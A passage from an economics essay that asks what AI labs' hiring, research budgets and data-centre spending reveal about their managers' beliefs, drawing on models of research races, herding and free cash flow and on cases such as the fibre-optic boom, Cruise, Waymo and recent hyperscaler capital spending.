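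The estimates differ because they define the second input differently. The baseline uses raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Labs responded by buying far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. The alternative uses experiments close to the size of the lab's largest model. If the price of compute halves while the largest model comes to need ten times as much compute, an experiment at full scale costs five times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the cost of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that the labs could not do without them.

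The data cannot show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute only from OpenAI in 2024, reportedly a third of training compute. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, so the number of full-scale experiments never changes in their data. The alternative estimate therefore depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices after accounting for training compute. They warned that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

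Figures from Epoch AI, the research institute where Trammell heads economics, give a very different ratio. Final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. At OpenAI, all other research computing cost about nine times as much as the final runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and using the wrong ratio would not change either estimate of σ if the true ratio were constant. But the ratio is unlikely to have stayed constant from 2014 to 2024, when the largest models grew enormously.

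The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated and which years are included. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with too much uncertainty to rule out 1. They nonetheless describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still called the evidence mixed, partly because nobody has established whether research experiments need to grow along with the largest models.

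The two answers imply very different hiring. Suppose a lab cannot get more compute this year, and compute accounts for 60% of its research costs. Ignoring duplication and rising pay, a 1% rise in V would raise the number of researchers it wants by σ/0.6 percent. That is 4.3% on Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate, 1.5% if σ is 0.89, and zero if σ is zero. Hiring therefore still responds when compute and researchers are moderate complements, and a shortage of compute makes it unresponsive only if researchers can hardly replace compute.

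Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the moderate case. In one version of its model, σ is about 0.83 and compute is fixed, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up progress about 30 times at most. A human lab would never get near that limit. If compute and researchers start out equally important, as the limit roughly implies, doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by 40%, and having ten times as many would multiply it by 2.8. Managers with a high enough V would still want the extra researchers.

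If compute and researchers are strong complements, a lab also has reason to recruit when new machines arrive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that compute becomes less valuable in research when it grows much faster than human labour and people are still needed for part of the work. A lab that had just received many new chips might therefore hire many researchers to use them, so its hiring would partly reflect what managers believed when they ordered the chips.

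### How labs divide their money

Labs spend more on compute than on people. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute cost more than everything else combined at the three companies with suitable data. The table shows each company's spending and, in brackets, its share of total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
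|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | at most $2.9 billion (30%) | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |

The Chinese figures come from the companies' IPO filings. Anthropic's figures come from news reports, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from expenses such as marketing. The companies spent about $1.40 to $3 on R&D compute for each dollar they spent on staff, including non-research staff.

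These shares mean that an outsider who watches only headcount sees the smaller part of a lab's budget, and its share has probably been shrinking. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) estimated that Anthropic's staff was growing 2.4-fold a year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, using figures from the company's share prospectus, reports that it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Much of that compute served customers, so the figure does not measure research spending, but it grew much faster than Anthropic had been adding people. The shares do not prove that compute is more useful than people at the margin, because a lab that divides its budget well gets the same return from the last dollar spent on each, however much it spends on either in total.

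### Parallel teams, start-ups and star researchers

A lab that has reached the best size for one team can start another, which is a good objection to the coordination limit. Large companies employ far more than 500 people by dividing them into groups that seldom need to talk to each other. Managers who expected a breakthrough might fund ten groups, each trying a different approach.

The number of research teams a lab should fund can rise much less than the value its managers place on a breakthrough. Suppose each team tries a different approach with an independent 20% chance of success, one success is as good as several, and a breakthrough is worth 50 times the cost of a team. The chance that the first ten teams fail and the eleventh succeeds is 2.1%, just enough to justify the eleventh team's cost, so the lab should fund 11. If managers decide that the breakthrough is worth twice as much,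 they should fund 14, an increase of only 27%.

If they instead think each approach has a 40% chance of success, they should fund only 6. At least one of the first few teams will probably succeed, so the rest are unnecessary. In this example, greater confidence in the technology reduces hiring by almost half. Real labs have a reason to fund more than 6 teams, because an additional team may bring the breakthrough forward by months and rivals may be close. But if a lab backs a single approach with a modest staff, its managers may be unusually sure of it.

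Companies can also get round a shortage of recruits by buying a group that already works well together. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI, the start-up that Noam Shazeer had co-founded after leaving Google. The deal gave Google a licence to the start-up's technology and brought Shazeer and some of his colleagues back. A few dozen people would barely change Google's headcount. The price is a much better indication of how much Google's executives wanted them, although it also covered the licence.

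The clearest sign of scarcity came in 2025, when Meta tried to recruit leading researchers from its rivals. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years. The same money could have paid more than 60 researchers $1 million a year each over that period, so Meta evidently thought one exceptional person was worth more than a large team of good ones. The production function above cannot represent this, because it treats all researchers as equal.

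Meta's executives may have expected AGI soon, but large amounts of compute can justify such offers even if they didn't. If a researcher makes $10 billion of computing 1% more productive, the improvement is worth $100 million a year, even if the models are only used to choose better advertisements. Meta had also fallen behind other labs that spring, and hiring a rival's best people slows the rival down. The offers are good evidence that Meta's executives valued particular researchers highly, but much weaker evidence of when they expected AGI.

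Pay at other labs is even harder to interpret, because once one company offers very high salaries, its competitors must raise theirs to keep their staff, whatever they believe about the technology.

### When headcount would be informative

An outsider first needs an accurate count of a company's staff. Since the end of 2023, market research companies' estimates of OpenAI's staff have been about twice those in news reports, according to a comparison published with Heninger and Kidd's figures. When researchers are scarce, a doubling of V might raise staff by only a third, so switching between the two sources could hide the whole increase or create a false one. A useful count would cover only researchers and engineers and come from the same source every year.

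Comparing labs in the same city is more useful than looking at one lab's growth, because the labs face similar salaries and chip shortages. If one lab recruits much faster than the others, and new funding or compute doesn't explain it, its managers probably now think research is worth more to them. Even then, they may only think that their own lab has become better at research.

Pay and headcount are more informative together than alone. If both rise, the lab wants more researchers than before. If headcount rises while pay falls, researchers have become easier to hire, perhaps because another company has laid some off, and managers' beliefs may not have changed. If pay rises while headcount stays flat, the lab may only be matching a rival's offers.

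Slow hiring is evidence of doubt mainly when a lab could easily hire faster. The strongest evidence would come from a lab that left posts empty despite having spare compute, money, plenty of qualified applicants and several promising projects that needed staff. Its managers would probably expect little from the additional research, unless they thought AI would soon do the work.

A sudden surge in hiring would be more revealing, because it is expensive when researchers are scarce. With λ and ε both at 0.5, a lab that doubled its research staff would have to pay each person four times as much. Its managers would do this only if V had risen to 5.7 times its earlier level, perhaps because they had come to expect AGI, or because they had found a product that customers would buy next year.

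## Why firms may spend more than they believe is warranted

When one lab raises salaries, its competitors have to raise theirs too, regardless of what they believe about the technology. Rivalry can similarly raise the rest of a company's budget. Managers may also spend heavily to protect their reputations, to impress other people, or because they have spare cash. An outsider who treats such spending purely as a sign of belief will overestimate the managers' confidence.

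### Research races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which each firm pays for its research at the start and the first to make the discovery takes the whole prize. A firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner, but it may still lose. When more firms enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win, yet the first discovery comes earlier. The firms spend more in total than they would if they set their budgets together, because each ignores how its own progress reduces the others' chances of winning.

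Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition can make firms do research faster, and take fewer risks, than is best for society. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, studied two firms that agree on how likely a new method is to work. If patents offer some protection and one firm is better at exploiting the method, the two put more effort into it than they would as partners.

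A simpler model, which Corchón sets out in *The theory of contests*, shows how much rivalry can add. Suppose n firms compete for a prize that each expects to be worth V, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x while its rivals spend R between them expects to gain

xV/(x + R) − x.

A firm should stop adding to its spending when one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when RV/(x + R)² = 1. If all n firms are identical, R is (n − 1)x, so each firm spends V(n − 1)/n² and the total is V(n − 1)/n.

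| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 0.04V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 0.01V |

Going from two firms to five raises total spending from 0.5V to 0.8V, where V is the expected value of the prize, even if no firm's forecast changes. Suppose an industry spends $40 billion on a technology that would be worth $200 billion to the winner if it worked. Two firms would spend that much between them if they gave the technology a 40% chance of working, and five firms would if they gave it a 25% chance. An outsider who saw only the total could not tell whether the firms put the chance at 40% or 25%.

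Each firm's budget makes sense given what the others spend. But two firms that spend $25 billion each on a $100 billion prize would have the same 50% chance of winning if they spent $1 billion each. They spend more than they think the prize warrants only in the sense that both would be better off if both spent less.

These results depend on how the race works. Sah and Stiglitz studied firms that can each run several projects aimed at the same discovery, and found conditions under which total research does not depend on the number of firms. In the earlier example, a single lab should fund 11 teams. If rivals that make the same discovery compete away all the profit, a team adds to its lab's profit only when every other team fails, whichever lab employs them. Five labs would then also fund 11 teams in total.

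Rivalry, too, is only a partial explanation. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that contestants who calculate correctly do not spend more than the prize on average, even when a small lead in spending nearly guarantees victory. But people do not always calculate correctly, and *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which participants together spent more than the prize was worth.

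One sign of a race is that a company's spending changes with its position relative to rivals. In the two-stage race modeled in *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987), the leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower with no way to jump ahead may give up even when it is only slightly behind, though its managers might still expect the technology to succeed.

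This test is imperfect because a rival's progress also shows that the technology works, as ChatGPT's success did for Google. A better test would be a company's last serious rival leaving the field for a reason unrelated to the technology's prospects, such as a court order. The company would then cut its budget if it had been spending mainly to beat its rival, but would carry on much as before if it wanted the technology for its own sake.

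### The fear of underinvesting

Executives often defend large budgets by pointing to the danger of falling behind. On an earnings call in July 2024, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, about the returns on AI spending if the industry was building too much. According to Sherwood News, he replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Alphabet had just reported quarterly capital spending of $13 billion, almost double the figure a year earlier, according to the NZ Herald. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought the risk of moving too slowly was higher.

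Pichai was comparing the sizes of two possible losses, not forecasting that demand would arrive. He said the comparison held even if Alphabet turned out to be overinvesting, and that failing to stay at the front had "a much more significant downside".

Suppose a company would lose nine times as much by building too little when demand arrives as by building too much when it does not. By the same rule as for a very large order of compute, the company should build if it thinks the chance of demand is above 10%. The start-up that risked bankruptcy faced the opposite ratio, so it needed a chance above 90%. If Pichai's remark is taken at face value, Alphabet's budget is weaker evidence of optimism, because managers could have approved it even if they thought demand would probably not arrive.

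Executives might exaggerate the danger of underinvesting because it is a convenient answer to shareholders worried about waste. If they really believe in the danger, their spending should fall when being late does less harm to the company, even if their forecasts stay the same. For example, a company that could rent plenty of computing power at short notice would have less reason to build ahead of demand.

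### Copying other managers

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another and ignore their own information. The paper assumed that good managers tend to make the same mistakes, so failing alone hurts a manager's reputation more than failing along with everyone else. *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) found that herding can occur without this assumption.

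The following numbers fit Ottaviani and Sørensen's version. Everyone initially gives a project a 60% chance of success. Each company has a private study of the project that has a 70% chance of being right. The first manager gets a favourable study and invests. Everyone infers the study's result from the investment and raises their estimate to 78%. The second manager gets an unfavourable study, which brings his own estimate back down to 60%.

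If the project would earn $100 million on success and lose $200 million on failure, investing now has an expected loss of $20 million. But the second manager wants people to think he foresaw the outcome. Success is still more likely than failure, so he invests to make them believe his study was favourable.

The manager would have invested whatever his study found, so the likelihood ratio of his decision is 1 and outsiders should learn nothing from it. The same is true of later managers in his position. An outsider who counted investments by five companies as five independent favourable studies would put the chance of success at 99%, when the evidence supports only 78%.

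Managers may also copy others because they think the others know something they don't. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who learn about a new technology partly by watching who else invests. Although all of them are rational, they can create a boom and then a bust in a technology that turns out to be unproductive. Their spending during such a boom reflects their beliefs, but those beliefs rest on much less evidence than the number of investors suggests.

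A company's internal studies would be the best way to detect herding for reputation, because managers who were herding would be approving projects that their own analysts advised against. Outsiders can seldom see these studies, but they can compare founders who control most of the votes with hired chief executives, who have more to fear from being wrong alone. If hired executives followed the industry's leader much more closely than founders did, reputation would probably be part of the reason. Outsiders should also give more weight to the first company to invest than to those that followed.

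### Spare cash

Some companies earn more than they can profitably invest. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the money left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would like to receive this money, but managers may prefer to spend it, because running a larger company brings them more power and usually higher pay.

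His main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. By then consumption had fallen and the industry needed to shrink, yet companies kept spending heavily on exploration. Estimates of the value of what they found ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about, as Exxon did when it bought a maker of office equipment.

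Jensen pointed to share prices as evidence that oil companies were spending too much on exploration. Between 1975 and 1981, their shares tended to fall when they announced more exploration and rise when they announced less, while industrial firms' shares responded to investment announcements in the opposite way. But share prices reflect what investors think, and oil executives might sincerely have disagreed with them.

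Bertrand and Mullainathan (2005) had a better test in *Profitable Investments or Dissipated Cash?* because they could see what the money bought. They studied auctions of federal oil and gas leases. They focused on the Gulf of Mexico, where public records show the bids and whether each tract proved productive (Chicago Booth, *Cash Flow and Outcomes*).

Companies with more cash spent more on oil and gas leases. If they had spent more because their prospects were better, or because they could finally afford good tracts, they should have ended up with more productive tracts. Instead they paid more per tract, bought about the same number and found no more oil or gas. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers were using the cash to make their jobs easier, perhaps by taking less care over their bids, rather than to make their companies bigger.

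The prices companies bid for drilling rights depended partly on how much money they had, even though these bids seem an ideal case for inferring beliefs from spending, since a higher bid presumably reflects an expectation of more oil. An outsider could separate the effect of cash from that of belief by looking at a firm's research spending after a windfall from an unrelated business. If spending rises and the extra projects do worse than the earlier ones, spare cash is a more likely cause than stronger belief in the research.

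Jensen thought that debt limits waste because managers must make the payments, and that companies raising new money face scrutiny from investors. Free cash flow therefore explains projects that a company funds from surplus profits better than it explains those the company has to borrow for.

### Spending to impress

Managers may place a large order partly for its effect on investors, recruits or rivals. A high share price usually depends on expectations of growth, which a bold project can help sustain. Discussing companies such as Enron and WorldCom, Jensen argued that an overvalued share price gives managers harmful incentives. They cannot earn enough to justify the price, so they may spend on acquisitions and projects that make rapid growth look plausible for a while. Researchers want computing power for their experiments, so a lab with an enormous data centre will also find it easier to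 recruit them. A large factory may persuade a rival that the market has no room for another.

Managers can believe in a project and also want to impress people with it. A signal may be good evidence of belief if it would be too expensive for bluffing managers, as when the entrepreneur in Leland and Pyle's model keeps a large stake in his project. Announcing a plan costs very little by comparison. A company that mainly wants attention will tend to announce large sums early, commit to much less, and schedule its announcements before a share sale. Spending that a company tries to keep secret cannot be meant to impress outsiders, so it is better evidence of what managers believe.

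### Fibre optics

In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, often along the same routes. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the industry's peak investment at about 1.5% of GDP, or roughly $150 billion a year.

WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said that traffic was doubling about every 100 days. Traffic had grown about that fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. But Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was only doubling every year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by nearly 2,000 and the second by 8.

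The technology worked better than almost anyone had expected. New equipment greatly increased how much data each strand of fibre could carry, which made the surplus of cable worse. Prices collapsed, and Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Most of the fibre was unused at the time, but that figure exaggerates the mistake, because digging a trench costs far more than putting extra strands in it. Traffic continued to grow, and later companies made good use of the cheap cable. The builders had been wrong about how soon demand would arrive and who would profit from it.

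Some insiders seem to have believed in the boom. Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, borrowed about $400 million from the company to avoid selling his shares. At Qwest, another builder of fibre networks, a jury found in 2007 that the former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, had illegally sold $52 million of shares while knowing the company was likely to miss its targets. An observer would not have seen this difference between the two executives in their companies' construction budgets.

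WorldCom's accounts were also misleading because they overstated its capital spending. In 2002 it admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as capital expenditure to make its profits look larger. Part of the capital spending it reported for 2001 was therefore fraudulent and is not evidence of confidence.

The boom probably had several causes. Companies were competing for the same customers, and investors rewarded them for growth. A manager at a rival whose traffic was only doubling each year might also have concluded that WorldCom was winning the new customers, when WorldCom's claim of faster growth was out of date.

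### Reality Labs

Meta's Reality Labs makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. It lost about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, on revenue of about $2 billion a year. In October 2021, when the company changed its name from Facebook, Zuckerberg wrote that he hoped the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, would reach a billion people within a decade.

Zuckerberg had told colleagues something similar in a 2015 email that later became public, predicting that virtual and augmented reality would be the next major computing platform in about ten years. He also gave a defensive reason to invest, since Facebook depended on phones whose software Apple and Google controlled. He may have thought that missing the next platform would cost far more than building one that nobody wanted. If so, his enormous budget does not show that he thought success was likely.

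Zuckerberg probably wasn't spending to impress investors, since many of them openly objected. Meta's shares fell by almost a quarter in one day in October 2022, after it said that Reality Labs would lose even more the next year. Meta also reported a sharp fall in profits and plans for more spending on data centres in the same announcement, so Reality Labs was only part of the reason. Jensen's theory fits better, because Meta had large advertising profits and Zuckerberg controlled most of the votes. He could keep funding a project he believed in even though other shareholders did not.

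The headsets worked, but far fewer people wanted to spend time in virtual worlds than Zuckerberg had hoped. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff and shifted money towards smart glasses, which were selling much better. His ten-year forecast runs until 2031, so it could still come true. But the expected profits have not arrived on time, and Meta's cuts suggest that the company no longer expects them to come from virtual worlds.

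### Driverless cars

General Motors bought Cruise, a developer of driverless cars, in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. Cruise planned to open a taxi service in San Francisco in 2019 but missed that date. In 2021 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that Cruise could have revenue of $50 billion a year by 2030. GM's executives probably believed this. In 2022, when the company knew as much as anyone about how well the cars worked, it paid $2.1 billion to buy out SoftBank, one of Cruise's largest outside investors.

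In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permit, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Much of that competition came from Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009. Sergey Brin said in 2012 that the public would be able to use driverless cars within five years, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until 2020. In 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. By early 2026 it was providing about half a million paid rides a week, or about 70,000 a day. The technology worked as forecast, but many years late. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profits, so outsiders cannot tell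 whether it will earn back what it has cost.

When GM withdrew from driverless taxis in December 2024, Alphabet's Waymo was already running them in several cities. GM had less money to spare than Alphabet, and its unit, Cruise, had fallen behind. An outsider could therefore learn more from the withdrawal about Cruise's prospects than about whether driverless taxis could work.

Alphabet's early spending on Waymo is also a poor guide to what the company expected. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said at a Morgan Stanley event in March 2026 that the company's investments range from fairly certain near-term ones to early experiments (Alphabet, 2026, transcript). She put the Waymo of five or ten years earlier among the experiments. Alphabet could pay for such work simply to learn whether driverless cars were possible.

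### The cases people remember

Fibre optics, Reality Labs and driverless cars are famous for their huge sums and conspicuous delays or losses, so they are not a random sample of large technology investments. When managers spend more than their own forecasts justify and the technology happens to succeed, people usually call them far-sighted. Amazon's early spending on cloud computing, for example, seldom appears in lists of reckless investments, whatever its managers expected at the time.

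These cases show that sincere managers can be wrong by a decade and that a budget can hide doubt or fraud, but they do not show how often either happens. To measure how much a large budget reveals about managers' beliefs, economists would need to know how often managers spend heavily on technologies they doubt. Much of the evidence about private beliefs comes from trials and leaked emails, so doubts are much harder to find at companies that avoid lawsuits.

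## What capital spending on AI implies about managers' forecasts

Five American companies account for most of the world's spending on AI data centres. Wachter and Wachter estimate that these companies' capital spending will equal 2.4% of American GDP in 2026, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications at the peak of the fibre-optic boom. The table below shows the amounts in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 and the estimates for 2027 come from Wachter and Wachter. The 2026 figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which collects the guidance that four of the companies had given investors by the end of October.

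| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Total for these four | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 720–740 | 985 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 (June forecast) | 105 |

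Up to 2025, Microsoft's figures cover financial years ending in June, and Oracle's cover years ending in May. The companies also define capital spending slightly differently, but the differences are small compared with the growth.

The four largest companies expect to spend about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, and they had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. None has given a figure for 2027, though Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald guesses that the four will spend about $1 trillion that year. Wachter and Wachter built their estimates from signed leases, customer contracts and recent growth.

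Changes in spending guidance do not always reflect changes in belief. When Meta raised its 2026 range by $10 billion in April, it mainly blamed higher component prices. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

Commitments for later years have grown even faster. Alphabet's future purchase commitments rose from $332 billion to $924 billion in the six months to the end of September, when it also had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Part of this is for energy, and part is for equipment that Alphabet will sell to customers. Microsoft's data-centre leases that had not yet begun rose from $93 billion to $197 billion in the nine months to March.

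Spare cash explains less of this spending than it might have two years ago. The four companies' cash flow after capital spending fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Jensen's theory is that managers with surplus profits tend to waste them, but Meta and Oracle have been raising tens of billions of dollars from outside investors to fund construction.

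### Working back from spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter made the most detailed attempt to infer managers' beliefs from these figures. They assume that the last dollar of investment just breaks even, as in the usual investment rule. They consider this conservative, because managers who expected a profit on the last dollar would have to expect an even larger improvement.

In the model, an AI business with capital K and productivity z produces output of z<sup>2/3</sup>K<sup>1/3</sup>. One more unit of capital adds (1/3)(z/K)<sup>2/3</sup> to output, and this must equal the user cost (required return plus depreciation). If the user cost is constant, z/K must be constant. A firm whose productivity doubles will therefore want twice as much capital, so growth in capital reveals growth in productivity.

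The calculation needs a starting amount of capital. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, and Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced what had worn out. They also assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so the companies must have started with 155/0.25, or $620 billion.

From 2024 to 2027 the companies' actual and expected spending comes to $2,452 billion. Suppose that productivity rose by a factor F just before this period. The companies would replace a quarter of their old capital, expand from $620 billion to $620 billion times F, and then replace a quarter of the larger amount in each of the next three years:

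620 × [0.25 + (F − 1) + 3 × 0.25F] = 2,452, which gives F ≈ 2.7.

On this estimate, managers believe that AI has already made their AI businesses about 2.7 times as productive, and they want about $1.67 trillion of capital to take advantage of it. At the paper's required return of 15%, each dollar of capital must bring in 40 cents a year before depreciation. The larger capital stock would therefore have to bring in about $670 billion a year, compared with $250 billion for the original stock. This is a forecast of revenue from data centres, and it could come true without AGI.

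Wachter and Wachter also calculated the factor for each company. It is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. These differences don't reliably show which managers are most optimistic. Oracle spent only $5 billion in 2022, so almost any serious entry into AI would have produced a high factor. Amazon's 2022 figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment. If half of Amazon's 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and has continued unchanged, the factor for the rest of its business is 3.0.

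### How much the factor depends on the assumptions

When Wachter and Wachter published their paper in June 2026, three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast or an estimate. Leaving out 2027 and applying the same formula to three years lowers the factor to 1.96. The table shows this and other changes. Wachter and Wachter calculated the first two results, and the rest come from changing the assumptions in their model.

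| Change to the calculation | Factor |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Capital loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| Leave out estimated spending for 2027 | 1.96 |
| Leave out 2026 as well | 1.4 |
| Investors' required return has fallen from 15% to 10% | 2.2 |
| A third of the spending is due only to rivalry | 1.9 |
| Companies build up their capital year by year | 3.5 |

The slower depreciation is plausible. Alphabet puts about 35% of its infrastructure spending into data centres, which it expects to use for 7 to 40 years, and it writes off its servers over six years. But Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was advancing quickly.

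The main estimate is too low because its formula treats the whole expansion as if it happened in 2024, so much of the new equipment has to be replaced by 2027. Most of the spending actually comes late in the period. The last row corrects for this by adding each year's spending and subtracting a quarter of the existing capital each year, which gives a stock of about $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original.

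The factor also rises with each year included, from 1.4 to 1.96 to 2.7. If managers had recognised the full gain before 2024, as the model assumes, they would have wanted all the extra capital at once. They may have started slowly because chips and electricity were scarce, or because they became more optimistic each year as they saw new models and customers. Data on total spending are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

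### Past gains and future chances

Managers might also be investing for a gain that has not happened yet. Wachter and Wachter's model allows for this. If productivity has not changed so far but has a chance p of rising J-fold next year, the amount of capital a firm wants grows by a factor of

(1 − p + pJ<sup>2/3</sup>)<sup>3/2</sup>.

A firm would want 2.7 times as much capital whether it were certain of a 2.7-fold gain, saw a 50% chance of a 4.9-fold gain, or saw a 10% chance of a 33-fold gain. The first belief amounts to expecting a very good cloud business, while the last is closer to seeing a small chance of AGI.

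Wachter and Wachter exclude the second and third possibilities by assumption. They set the chance of a further jump at almost zero until 2028, so all spending up to 2027 must reflect a gain already made. They admit that this is unrealistic and that the gain already made would be somewhat smaller if managers had been anticipating another.

For both 2028 and 2029, they assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump the following year. They chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty about a yes-or-no event and because published forecasts of AGI vary widely. This gives three scenarios for 2030.

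| Further jumps | Probability | Growth AI adds to GDP | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The companies' spending determines the size of each jump in this table but does not affect the probabilities, so the paper does not show that managers see a 25% chance of a singularity.

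After 2030 the model uses a 4% yearly chance of a jump, which Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices. Dividends on large American companies are so low relative to share prices that investors seem to expect dividends to grow about 7% a year above inflation. But companies also return cash by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits, so 4% may be too high. The estimate also reflects investors' expectations rather than managers'.

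For comparison with an AGI forecast, Wachter and Wachter interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. They estimate that this would require the AI sector to grow 22-fold after 2027. Managers who were sure of that growth would want far more capital than the five companies are buying, but the industry could not build that much by 2027.

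### Bubbles, races and caution

Wachter and Wachter say they have estimated the gain managers believe in, which may not have occurred. If managers are collectively too optimistic, customers will not pay enough, share prices will fall and some companies may go bankrupt, but the estimate of what managers believed could still be correct.

A race is a more serious problem, because it can raise spending without any change in belief. Wachter and Wachter cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz's work on races and accept that the five companies may be building for market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Partly for this reason, they calculate a factor for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. Since even the lowest factor is 2.0, they conclude that managers must expect a large gain.

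That check accounts for companies all counting on the same customers, but not for companies defending their existing business. Suppose Alphabet's managers thought AI would add nothing to profits, but that they would lose much of their search business without it. They might spend as much as they do now, and the formula would still give a factor of 3.1. The spending would show that they expected AI to be important to their customers, which is a weaker belief than expecting it to be very profitable.

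Managers may also spend less than their beliefs justify because they dislike risk, prefer familiar methods or want a quiet life. A company with market power may build too little to keep prices high. Wachter and Wachter note that their figures are conservative compared with some executives' public forecasts. But budgets doubled in a year, which is hard to reconcile with managers wanting a quiet life, so rivalry seems the larger source of error at present.

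### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The hyperscalers build much of this capacity for frontier labs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its initial public offering, details a lab's side of these deals. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its compute spending equaled 74% of revenue, with $2.4 billion going to serving customers and $9.7 billion to research and development.

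An amended filing added third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose 47% in three months to $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. One cause was a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit. The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Anthropic evidently needed more compute than it had reserved, a possibility Amodei had raised in February. Because these rentals met an immediate need, they are weak evidence of what its managers expect in 2030.

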